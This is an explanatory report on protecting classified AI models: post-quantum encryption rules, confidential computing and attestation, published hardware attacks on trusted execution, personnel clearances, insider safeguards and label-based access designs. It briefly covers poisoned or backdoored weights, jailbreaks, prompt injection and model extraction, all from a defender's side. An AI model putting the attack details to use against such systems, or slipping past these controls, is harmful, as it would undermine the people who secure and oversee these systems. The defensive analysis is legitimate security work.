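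The replacement for key agreement, ML-KEM, also needs longer messages than the old methods. In IKEv2, a common protocol for setting up encrypted network tunnels, the ML-KEM public key doesn't fit easily into the opening message. NSA therefore expects machines to first do a smaller key exchange using an old method, then run ML-KEM inside the resulting encrypted channel.

### Which encryption may protect classified data

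NSA must approve both the algorithm and the product or solution used to encrypt classified data. An agency can buy high-grade equipment that NSA certifies for government use, or it can combine commercial products under the Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program. The commercial route generally relies on two independent layers of encryption, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The layers can come from different manufacturers, but NSA's *CSfC Components List* also allows some pairs from one company, such as the hardware and software layers in a Curtiss-Wright storage device. An authorizing official must approve the combination, and the agency must register it with NSA.

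Commercial products must use the algorithms in NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which is replacing an older suite that quantum computers could partly break. Unlike most controls in DoD's AI guide, CNSA 2.0 has exact settings, which are the same at every classification level.

| Task | Algorithm | Example for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Weights, retrieved reports and logs |
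| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 | A link between two servers |
| Signing anything | ML-DSA-87 | Model files from a supplier |
| Signing software or firmware | LMS or XMSS | A server's start-up code |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Checking files after a transfer |

Public websites often list SHA-256 hashes for the models they offer, but SHA-256 is not approved for general use under CNSA 2.0. Staff could check the published hash on the unclassified side, then compute a SHA-384 hash for the transfer.

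The deadlines come from a Committee on National Security Systems policy and from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US program that evaluates commercial security products. NSA's FAQ gives the committee's dates. *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a summary of a NIAP policy letter by the test laboratory atsec, gives NIAP's dates.

| Date | Requirement | Set by |
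|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 | Committee |
| 1 January 2027 | No new evaluations of products that lack even the older suite | NIAP |
| 1 January 2028 | No new evaluations of products unless every cryptographic function complies with CNSA 2.0 | NIAP |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies must have phased out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | Committee |
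| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory in use | Committee |

The committee allows exceptions to its dates, and agencies will probably need them in 2027. Commercial security products on national security systems generally have to pass a NIAP evaluation, but NIAP will accept products that meet only the older suite until the end of 2027. An agency that buys an encryption device that spring might find few evaluated products that meet the new rule. Equipment with a valid evaluation stays approved until that evaluation expires, but the committee revoked eight years of earlier waivers when it updated its policy.

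Civilian agencies have separate deadlines. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives them until the end of 2030 to replace key agreement in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures. The order excludes national security systems from these deadlines but requires NSA to report on their progress by 19 December 2026. The implementing memorandum, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), excludes those systems entirely. DoD's post-quantum strategy, which MeriTalk dates to the day after the order, requires every DoD system to support quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2030 and use it by the end of 2031, unless DoD notes an exception.

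FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or software that encrypt data and hold keys. Certification under it is enough for a civilian agency's unclassified model or a contractor's network that holds controlled unclassified information. For a Secret network, certification is typically one of several conditions, so it may not be enough on its own for a hardware security module to protect Secret weights. Stern counts most DoD and intelligence systems, including NIPRNet, as national security systems, which narrows the exemption for unclassified systems. The June order directs NIST to speed up its validation of modules and calls for a rule requiring covered contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the quantum-resistant ones, by the end of 2030.

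For both development and deployment, DoD's AI guide lists cryptographic protection (SC-13) for the infrastructure and the model, and encryption of stored information (SC-28(1)) for the model. It lists key management (SC-12) only for the infrastructure during development, and the deployment list also omits protection of data in transit (SC-8). Owners should add both controls at deployment, since a deployed model's keys are in daily use and its traffic includes every prompt. When they do, NSA requires them to select the "NSA approved" option in controls such as SC-12.

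### Weights in use

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the weights from memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor uses a key that stays inside the chip to encrypt the memory of one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. A compatible accelerator blocks outside access to its own memory.

The agency also needs evidence that a server really is running in this mode before it sends the model's key. Remote attestation provides that evidence:

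1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the accelerator and checks its certificate and firmware.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a random number from the agency's key server.
4. The processor produces a report containing the software's hash, the random number and the temporary public key. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
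5. The key server checks the signature and certificate, and compares the hash with a list of approved software. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's data key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the data key, then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

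If someone has altered the serving software, its hash changes and the key server withholds the data key. Approved software can still have bugs even when its hash matches, and anyone who takes control of it while it is running can read the weights. On an air-gapped network, staff have to import the manufacturers' certificates and lists of revoked keys, so the key server may keep accepting a compromised chip for a while.

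Encryption slows a model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, and less with larger batches and longer inputs. Most of the loss comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the accelerator. In 2023, NVIDIA put the H100's encrypted transfer rate at about 4 GB per second. At that rate, a 140 GB model takes 35 seconds to load, but it loads only at start-up. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell accelerators run nearly as fast with encryption as without it, but an agency should measure the loss on its own workload.

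### Attacks on the protected hardware

The hardware is weaker against someone who can open the server. In autumn 2025, several research teams published attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used an interposer that cost about $50 to redirect memory traffic after the machine had passed its start-up checks, which defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. The interposer in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) cost under $1,000 and recorded traffic to the newer DDR5 memory used in current servers.

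Both attacks exploit a compromise that chipmakers made for speed. The processor encrypts identical data at the same address the same way each time, so an observer who can't read the data can still see when a value repeats. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover the signing keys that processors use for attestation. With one of those keys, an attacker could sign a false report from an unprotected machine, and a key server that trusted the report would send that machine the model's data key. They also showed that the attack undermines attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, which depends on the processor beside them.

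Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products. But StackWarp, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA published in January 2026, needed only software. It let someone who controlled an AMD server interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD issued a fix.

An agency can limit the damage by having its key server accept reports only from machines it has registered, which makes a signing key from a second-hand processor useless. It should also log every time someone opens a server. DoD's guide doesn't mention confidential computing. The closest controls on its lists are isolation of security functions (SC-3) and protection of information in shared resources (SC-4). In a locked room, confidential computing is most useful against administrators who work remotely. The locks and a second person probably matter more against an administrator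 who can enter the room.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for readable numbers in memory. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted values without decrypting them. If E stands for encryption and D for decryption, then

D(E(a) + E(b)) = a + b and D(E(a) × E(b)) = a × b

where the operations on the encrypted values are special versions of addition and multiplication. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server could run one without being able to read the user's text.

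Computing on encrypted values is far too slow in practice. An encrypted value takes up much more space than the original number. Each operation also adds a little random error, and regularly clearing it takes a great deal of computing. Functions such as softmax, which are not simple sums and products, must be approximated, which adds still more multiplications.

*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took about ten minutes on one accelerator to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 model with only 110 million weights. Later work is much faster. *Cachemir* (2026) reports generating each token in under 100 seconds with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token summary would take more than eight hours, while an accelerator produces it in a few seconds without encryption. A model with 70 billion weights would take several times longer.

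These systems also don't protect a model's weights from theft, because they encrypt the user's text while the server holds the weights in readable form. Encrypting the weights as well would make each multiplication slower. NSA has not approved any form of homomorphic encryption for general use in national security systems, so an agency would have to consult NSA before using one, even for a small model.

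### Models on devices that an enemy can capture

A drone that has to recognize vehicles without a radio link must carry its model's weights, so it can't be built to RAND's recommendation of keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. If the drone must also start by itself, the decryption key has to be on board too, and whoever captures the drone gets both the encrypted weights and the key.

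It is better for a technician to load the key just before launch and for the drone to hold it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and loses power, it then contains only encrypted weights. If it lands intact with a working battery, the key and the readable weights are still in memory, so the designers need a way to erase them. They can add sensors that detect an opened case, a cut wire or an unusual temperature and immediately wipe the key. Resin around the chips makes them harder to reach without damage. The upper two of the four FIPS 140-3 security levels require some of these protections for the cryptographic module, but not for the accelerator where the model runs.

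Wiping the key after a period without contact would protect the model on a drone that nobody has opened yet. But an enemy could then disable every drone in the area by jamming their radios for long enough. A shorter timer protects the model better but makes the mission easier to disrupt, so the right setting depends on how much the enemy would gain from the weights.

For AI systems in general, DoD recommends an intelligence assessment of whether the system gives its forces a technical advantage. If it does, the protection should follow DoD's anti-tamper directive and its rules for critical program information. DoD lists tamper resistance only for the acquisition stage, which makes sense because sensors and resin are difficult to add later. However, someone also has to check that the sensors and resin still work after repairs.

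Anti-tamper measures mostly delay an enemy, because a well-equipped laboratory can study several captured drones and learn from its mistakes on the first. It is safer to assume that the enemy will eventually read the weights. Designers can then give the drone a small model, trained only for its task and without highly classified data, and keep a replacement model ready in case the enemy learns to evade the original.

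### What encryption leaves open

Encryption doesn't protect a model from the people who are allowed to use it. The system decrypts the weights for every legitimate request, so an analyst can still collect the model's answers to train an imitation or prompt it to reproduce reports it memorized. Encryption helps against a thief who copies the weight files, but not against an attacker who calculates the weights from the model's answers. RAND's claim that encrypted weights help reduce the threat of model extraction is therefore true only of the first kind of attack.

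Encryption also preserves any poisoning already in the weights. Neither a valid AES-GCM tag nor a supplier's signature is evidence that the model is clean. Attestation has the same weakness, because the key server will release a poisoned model's key without warning if the model's hash is on the approved list.

Encryption can even make poisoning harder to detect. A scanner can't examine an encrypted file, so staff have to run their checks before they encrypt the model or inside the protected machine. The supplier of a closed model might also use confidential computing to hide its weights from the agency. This protects the supplier's investment but prevents the agency from searching the weights for signs of a backdoor. An agency that expects to do such a search should put the right to inspect the weights in the contract, because it won't be able to gain access later by technical means.

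## Who may handle or use a classified model?

Encryption can't protect a model from the analysts and administrators whose work requires the readable version, so a classified system also depends on who those people are and what each of them can do. Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives publishes, lets a person have access to classified information on three conditions:

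1. An agency head or a designated official has found the person eligible. This finding is the clearance, and it normally follows a background investigation.
2. The person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement.
3. The person has a need to know the information.

Need-to-know is usually the narrowest condition. Someone in the executive branch has to determine that the person needs specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorized government task. In the earlier example, a Secret clearance makes an analyst eligible for the headquarters' field reports, but he may read a particular report only if his work calls for it. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for historians and some former officials, including presidents, but not for engineers.

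The order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". An administrator who can open the log of analysts' questions therefore has access to it, even if he never reads it. As a result, more people need clearances than read classified documents in their jobs.

A "classified model" can be a model that runs on a classified network or one trained on classified data. An open-weight model contains nothing secret when it arrives on a Secret network, so the people who built it need no clearance. If the headquarters then trains it on Secret reports, anyone who handles the new weights should meet all three conditions.

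### Compartments and contractors

To access sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a person usually also needs an investigation at the Top Secret level, a separate SCI eligibility decision, another nondisclosure agreement and a briefing for each compartment. The work must take place in a specially accredited room. The order also lets a few senior officials create special access programs for information under exceptional threat, and the number of people with access to each program should be "reasonably small".

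These rules are awkward for a large document store because its administrator may be able to read more than anyone who uses it. If a store holds reports from five compartments and no analyst has access to more than two, an administrator who can open the whole store still needs access to all five. The agency can accept that for one or two people, or it can split the store and assign a different administrator to each part.

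The main rule for contractors is 32 CFR Part 117, which governs how private companies handle classified information. The company needs a facility clearance, a finding that it is eligible to do classified work. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a particular need. Its senior managers and security officers need clearances, it must run a program against insider threats, and the government examines whether foreign owners could influence it. If a cleared company lacks permission to store classified material on its own premises, its engineers work at a government site.

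A foreign-controlled company may also need a finding that giving it access to the most sensitive categories of classified information is in the national interest. The government once declined to drop this requirement because those categories raise issues of their own, according to older rule text in InsuranceNewsNet's *National Industrial Security Program*.

The security requirements still apply when an agency has a contractor run the model. DoD applies its AI guide to its own systems and to those that companies operate on its behalf.

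### What each role can see and change

| Role | Can see | Can change | Needs clearance and need-to-know for |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Answers, the reports the system retrieves for him, and his own past prompts | His prompts, and the document store if he may upload files | The reports he asks about |
| Retrieval administrator | Every document in the store | Which documents the model can find, and who may read them | The whole store, including every compartment in it |
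| Engineer with access to weights | Weights and test results, and often real prompts when tracing a fault | The model's behaviour | Those prompts, and any classified training data |
| System administrator | Potentially everything on the server, including logs and memory | Serving software, accounts and settings | The most sensitive material on the server |
| Key holder | Nothing directly, but he can unlock encrypted files that he or an accomplice obtains | Which machines can decrypt the model | Whatever the keys protect |
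| Supplier's engineer | Whatever the contract allows, from error counts to live prompts | Updates and filters, if the agency lets him install them | Whatever he can see, and his employer needs a facility clearance |
| Penetration tester | Whatever the attack reaches, including other users' documents | Whatever the written authority for the test permits | Everything the attack might reach |

Administrators may be able to do more damage than analysts, even if they have less interest in the intelligence. An analyst might read 20 summaries a day, while the system administrator could read the questions of all 300 analysts, which together reveal what the headquarters is worried about. A retrieval administrator who sets one permission wrong could show a restricted report to everyone who asks a related question.

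Combining the roles of system administrator and key holder is dangerous because an administrator can copy the encrypted weight files and a key holder can decrypt them, so one person with both roles can steal the model alone. Small installations are the most likely to combine these roles because they may have only two or three cleared technicians.

### Safeguards against insiders

SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls, has several that apply here. Separation of duties (AC-5) prevents one person from holding a dangerous combination of jobs. Dual authorization (CM-5(4)) requires two people to approve certain changes. Logging of privileged functions (AC-6(9)) records how administrators use their extra powers. Personnel screening (PS-3) checks people before they get access and again at intervals, and one of its enhancements covers citizenship.

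Suppose an engineer wants to change the software that runs the summarizing model. He submits the change, and a second engineer reads it and repeats the 400 tests with hidden instructions. The administrator can install the change only after both engineers approve it under their own accounts. The system sends a record of each step to a log server that the security office runs, because an administrator who ran that server could delete the evidence of his own misuse.

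A rough calculation shows how much the second person helps. Suppose one person in 1,000 would sabotage the model, and n people can change it. The chance that the group contains at least one saboteur is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If one person in 1,000 were willing to sabotage a model, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that a group contains at least one such person would be 2 percent for 20 people and 9.5 percent for 100. If a change needs two approvals, sabotage requires two willing people, and the chance that a group contains at least two is about 0.02 percent for 20 people and under 0.5 percent for 100. The calculation assumes that people become willing independently, which may not hold, because a foreign service that recruits one employee may use him to recruit another.

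Dual approval also fails if an intruder has taken over two employees' computers. To counter this, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to the weights, so that nobody can propose and approve a change overnight. Dual approval probably fails more often because a colleague approves whatever he receives. Even a careful colleague can't review new weights by reading them, and can confirm only that the hash is right and that the model passed its tests.

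Screening has limits too, because it mostly examines a person's past. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND also cites a DoD study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Training colleagues to report such behaviour may catch some insiders whom screening misses, though warning signs are easier to recognize after an arrest. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires DoD's security framework for AI to cover insider threats and training in AI security.

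### How many people may get near the weights

RAND proposes five security levels for AI developers, which differ in the attackers they are meant to stop. Its limits on people start at the third level.

| Level | Meant to stop | Rules on people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most opportunistic professional hackers | The whole relevant development team may have access |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them |
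| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | The same limits, plus a reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons staff |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | The same limits, plus a rule that nobody works with the system alone |

Above the third level, RAND keeps the same limits and every other third-level rule, and adds supervision. At the fourth level, even two people together should need further approval to reach the machines. Analysts who only send prompts don't count towards any of the limits, so the headquarters could keep all 300 of its users.

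RAND's experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND points out that the dispute matters less if people work through an interface that makes copying difficult. One option is to limit each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month. But a compressed copy of the 70-billion-weight summarizing model takes up 35 gigabytes, so one researcher could smuggle out the whole model within three years, and 35 researchers working together could do it in a month.

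The limits are also hard to apply to a classified network. RAND wrote for companies guarding their own models, and it bars third parties from the weights altogether. When a commercial model runs in a cloud on a classified network, the developer, the cloud provider and the agency may all have staff close to the weights, and each could regard the other two as third parties. They would need to agree on one list of people allowed access. Executive Order 13526 directs agencies to keep access in line with mission needs and security but doesn't set a number, and a commander who wants a tool quickly may interpret mission needs broadly.

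### OpenAI's staff in classified environments

OpenAI published some of its terms with DoD on 28 February 2026 and added to them on 2 March. They cover what the company calls "classified environments". *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) describes these as classified networks. The published terms don't name SIPRNet or JWICS. They exclude the National Security Agency and DoD's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

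OpenAI says it will have cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", in addition to its cleared engineers. It also says its setup lets it independently verify that DoD does not cross OpenAI's limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The company doesn't say how many staff this involves or whether "in the loop" means approving uses, reading prompts or giving advice.

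Checking how people use a model on a Secret network typically means examining Secret prompts. Software can do most of this, but when a filter flags an exchange, someone has to read it to find out whether it was a real violation. An OpenAI employee can do so only if the government agrees that the employee has a need to know, so the government has some control over how independent the company's verification can be. A cleared researcher who finds a dangerous fault also can't describe it freely to colleagues without clearances, who may be the ones able to fix it. The researcher would have to reproduce the fault with invented text on an unclassified copy of the model.

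### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented failure of supplier access involved unclassified networks. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain DoD's cloud systems. Those engineers couldn't have direct access, so Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, entered their commands. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which don't cover classified information but, as ProPublica noted, include material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica also found that Microsoft used a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for civilian agencies, including parts of the Justice Department.

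The escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what they were typing, according to ProPublica. One escort, quoted in Breached.company's *The Silent Risk*, said the team trusted the commands not to be malicious but "really can't tell". According to the same article, the team of roughly 50 people handled hundreds of interactions a month, or fewer than 20 each, so the main problem was probably a lack of expertise rather than workload. There is no public evidence that the engineers in China used the arrangement to spy.

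DoD's own oversight was weak. John Sherman, its chief information officer under President Biden, said he probably should have known about the practice. ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft submitted to DoD did not mention foreign engineers, although Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for DoD's cloud services within days of the first report, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". The rules DoD issued in September were narrower. They ban suppliers from using staff based in China but require companies to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, as ProPublica reported. The record-keeping requirement implies that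 DoD has not banned all foreign engineers.

The case shows that a clearance proves little about someone's ability to supervise technical work. An escort or second approver has to understand a command well enough to know when to refuse it. Agencies that import commercial models face a similar problem, since cleared staff bring in weights that uncleared engineers produced and that nobody can read. But staff can test a model for weeks before anyone uses it, while an escort may have only minutes to judge a command.

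### Who controls an update

NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contracts or other means. The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a supplier could break it without touching a model. The federal appeals court in Washington used much the same reasoning when it upheld DoD's designation of Anthropic.

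The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year if national security requires it, but must report each waiver in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Suppliers have good reasons to want some control. If a new jailbreak is found on the public version of a model, the supplier may be able to write a filter against it the same day. It may also want to check that customers respect the limits in its contract. But OpenAI's control over its own filters, announced three months before the memorandum, could conflict with the new rule. Because a filter that refuses a request prevents one use of the system, making the filter stricter could need government approval under NSPM-11, depending on how officials interpret "materially modify". OpenAI also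 says it could end the contract if DoD broke its terms. In a cloud-only deployment, that could leave the armed forces without the model unless the agreement lets them keep running it.

The agency can resolve most of the conflict by letting the supplier's cleared staff read alarms and test results but not install anything. The supplier would send signed updates, and the agency's own engineers would test each one, approve it under the two-person rule and keep the old version ready. The agency could agree in advance on a shorter test for urgent fixes. The government would have the final decision and could reject even an update that the supplier considers essential for safety. A supplier that can't accept this would have to refuse the work or seek a waiver.

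An air gap prevents anyone at the supplier's office from reaching the model over the internet. Agencies still need to check for licences that expire, software that stops when it can't contact the supplier, and administrator accounts held by the supplier's on-site engineers.

### Strict access and delay

Each of these safeguards needs cleared people, and clearing them takes time. Top Secret clearances took roughly eight months on average in early 2025, though waits change from quarter to quarter and may be shorter now. A supplier might replace its model twice before a new engineer is cleared to see how the first version behaves on a classified network. Companies can't clear a reserve of engineers in advance because Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to establish a need for access before starting the clearance process. An interim clearance can let someone begin some Secret work earlier,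 but generally not work with compartmented information.

Staffing a post around the clock makes the shortage worse. Each post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so an agency needs at least five people. If nobody may work alone, it needs nine, before allowing for holidays and illness. Nine people is almost half of the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy a model's weights.

NSPM-11 gave agencies until 3 October to update their procurement procedures so that new models arrive faster. It also orders partnerships to protect leading AI technology, and under these the government may help companies vet their staff. Such vetting could help a company find a spy among its employees, but it doesn't replace a clearance.

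Agencies can save more time by reducing the work that needs access than by relaxing the conditions for access. A supplier's engineers can investigate most faults on an unclassified copy of the model with invented reports, while cleared agency staff send them error counts and descriptions that a reviewer has approved. This doesn't work for a fault that appears only with real reports, or for a model that the agency has trained on classified data. System and retrieval administrators have the weakest case for an exception, because they can access nearly everything. In an emergency, the order lets an agency head disclose classified information to someone who isn't eligible, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, so a model outage would rarely qualify.

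## Can one model serve people with different clearances?

One model can serve people with different clearances if its weights hold nothing that any of them is barred from seeing, and if separate software decides which documents it receives for each person. An unclassified commercial model connected to a document store can meet both conditions. A model trained on classified reports can't serve a mixed group in this way, because anyone who queries it may receive information from those reports. This reasoning comes from 1970s rules for computers that people with different clearances had to share.

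### The Bell–LaPadula rules

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a mathematical description of such a computer, and they added the rule about writing in later work. Every person and every file has a label made up of a level l and a set of compartments C. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) if l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

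The model has two main rules:

- Reading: a person, or a program acting for him, may read a file only if his label dominates the file's label.
- Writing: he may write to a file only if its label is equal to his own or dominates it.

The second rule is needed even if people know what they may share, because a program running for a Top Secret analyst could copy what it reads into a Secret file, either through a bug or because someone planted code in it. The rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the program, which is useful when the program is a language model. An analyst who needs to write a Secret report logs in at Secret and can't open Top Secret files during that session. A further rule enforces need-to-know by letting agencies restrict individual files to named people.

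Neither of the labels Secret//A and Secret//B dominates the other. Someone who combines material from both must give the result the lowest label that dominates both, called the join:

(l₁, C₁) ⊔ (l₂, C₂) = (max(l₁, l₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

The join of Secret//A and Top Secret//B, for example, is Top Secret//A,B.

Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the Bell–LaPadula rules don't cover covert channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a computer takes to respond. The rules also protect secrecy but don't prevent tampering. A person with a low label may add text to a file with a higher one, and an attacker could use this to poison a document store. *enclawed* (2026) describes a gateway for AI assistants that uses Bell–LaPadula because disclosure was the main concern. It leaves the corresponding rules for integrity, known as the Biba model, to future work.

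### What label does a trained model get?

Suppose an agency trains a model on Secret reports from compartments A and B. Because models memorize some of their training text, any answer could contain material from either compartment, so the model is labeled Secret//A,B. An analyst cleared for Secret//A isn't allowed to read its answers because he lacks access to compartment B, and a Top Secret clearance wouldn't change that. He could still send the model a prompt, because the rules allow writing upwards, but he couldn't read the reply.

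A model also reads documents and sends out text, so it needs a clearance as well as a classification. *LLM Censorship* (2023) gives each model a single level that serves as both. There seems to be no public American rule specifically for labelling weights. But summaries of classified material must keep its markings, and it would be hard to argue that weights trained on that material are exempt.

The weights can't in practice be split into a part for A and a part for B, because each report adjusts the same numbers during training. Take a single weight that starts at 0. A report from compartment A moves it halfway towards 10, to 5, and a report from B then moves it halfway towards 4, to 4.5. A's contribution can't be recovered from 4.5 alone, because two reports that pulled towards 2 and 8 would have produced the same number. In a real model the size of each step also depends on all the steps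 before it, so an engineer who recorded A's adjustment still couldn't subtract it cleanly at the end. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general ability without damaging the model. The reliable way to exclude A is to train a new model without A's reports.

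The join can also be too low. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A fuel order, a cancelled leave list and a harbour booking might each be unclassified, while a summary that combines them reveals a ship's departure. The join of three unclassified labels is unclassified, so software that follows the formula will mark the summary unclassified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) raises a similar concern about faster declassification, which could let an adversary piece together secrets from separately released documents. Someone who knows the subject has to catch such cases, because no formula for labels can.

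### DoD's plans to train on classified data

DoD has considered training models on classified data anyway. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, summarizing MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on this data. Until then, language models on classified networks could process classified documents but not be trained on them. A copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre. DoD would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. DoD intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. The account relies on one US defense official.

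Training a model on classified data is attractive because it could improve the model's answers. The model could draw on past events that never became public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Outside experts have warned more generally that giving AI tools sensitive data could lead to leaks. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tools less effective, according to The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* Brian Raymond, who has a commercial interest in the question because he runs the data company Unstructured, prefers retrieval because it lets analysts fetch only what their job allows. Another founder in the business, quoted in Fortune (2026), values the market for secure AI infrastructure at about $2 billion.

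Labeling a model with every compartment in its training data could leave it with few permitted users. If each of five compartments admits 40 percent of the headquarters' 300 analysts, and membership in one is unrelated to membership in another, only about three analysts (300 × 0.4⁵) could query a model trained on all five. Real compartments probably overlap more, but the most broadly trained model would still have the fewest permitted users. DoD hasn't explained publicly how it would label such a model or who could use it.

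There is no public evidence that the training has begun. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agreements of 1 May were for deployment. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that DoD needs several models because the leading one changes every month. That is a good argument against training on classified data, although he didn't present it as one. DoD would have to repeat the training and tests for each new model, whereas a document store works with whichever model is best at the time.

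### Four designs compared

The four main designs differ in what enforces the access rules. The last column assumes five compartments at one classification level.

| Design | Label of the weights | What enforces access | What the agency maintains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per label | The join of its training data | Logins and separate networks | Up to 32 models |
| Shared model with filtered retrieval | Unclassified | The search software | One model and a labelled document store |
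| One adapter per compartment | Unclassified base, with a label for each adapter | The software that loads adapters | One model and 5 to 31 adapters |
| Refusal by role | The join of all training data | The model's own judgement | One model |

### One model per label

Staff sort the training documents by label, then train a separate copy of the model for each label, using only documents that the label dominates. They install each copy where users with that label can reach it. Conventional access controls restrict who can connect, and no prompt can extract a report that the copy was not trained on.

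Five compartments have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, including none, and 20 compartments have over a million. Storing 32 copies of a 140-gigabyte model takes only a few drives, but if each copy had to pass the 400 tests with hidden instructions described earlier, every new version would need 12,800 tests. An agency would probably train copies for a few common combinations and leave out the rest. Training one copy per classification level, without any compartmented material, would be simpler still, but it would leave out the intelligence that analysts may want most.

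### A shared model with filtered retrieval

Here the model stays unclassified and learns nothing from the agency's documents. Each network can have its own copy of the same weights, so sharing a model doesn't require a connection across the air gap. An answer takes five steps:

1. When staff add a document to the store, the software gives each passage the document's label.
2. An analyst logs in, and the identity system supplies his label and any need-to-know lists he is on.
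3. The search software excludes every passage he may not read, then ranks the others by similarity to his question.
4. The model receives the question and the best-ranked passages, and writes an answer.
5. The software labels the answer and clears the passages from the model's working memory.

In the third step, the software should filter passages before ranking them. If it ranks first, it might find ten passages, remove seven and leave the model with three poor ones. An analyst could also infer from a sudden shortage of results that restricted reports on the subject exist.

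*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes filtering retrieval by the user's role and clearance. It gives the example of a NATO user cleared for Confidential documents who gets the model to reproduce a Secret one. If the filter works, no jailbreak or prompt injection can make the model reveal a passage it never received in that session.

The design depends on correct labels. If one passage in 1,000 carried too low a label and each answer used ten passages, about 1 percent of answers would contain a mislabelled passage. That would be 60 answers a day if 300 analysts each asked 20 questions, though many of those analysts would be entitled to read the passage anyway. If the pilot that DoD ordered in October succeeds, an automated system will become the authoritative reference for all of DoD's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the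 Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also produce mistakes faster.

The search software enforces the access rules for users but must be able to read everything in the store itself, so a bug in it could expose any compartment. But it is a conventional program, and engineers can check its filter with test accounts for every combination of labels in use.

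### One adapter per compartment

An adapter, a small set of extra weights, can hold what a model learns from one compartment. In the common method known as LoRA, engineers freeze a table of weights W and train two thin tables, U and V, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + UV

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin tables have a width of 16, the adapter for W has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

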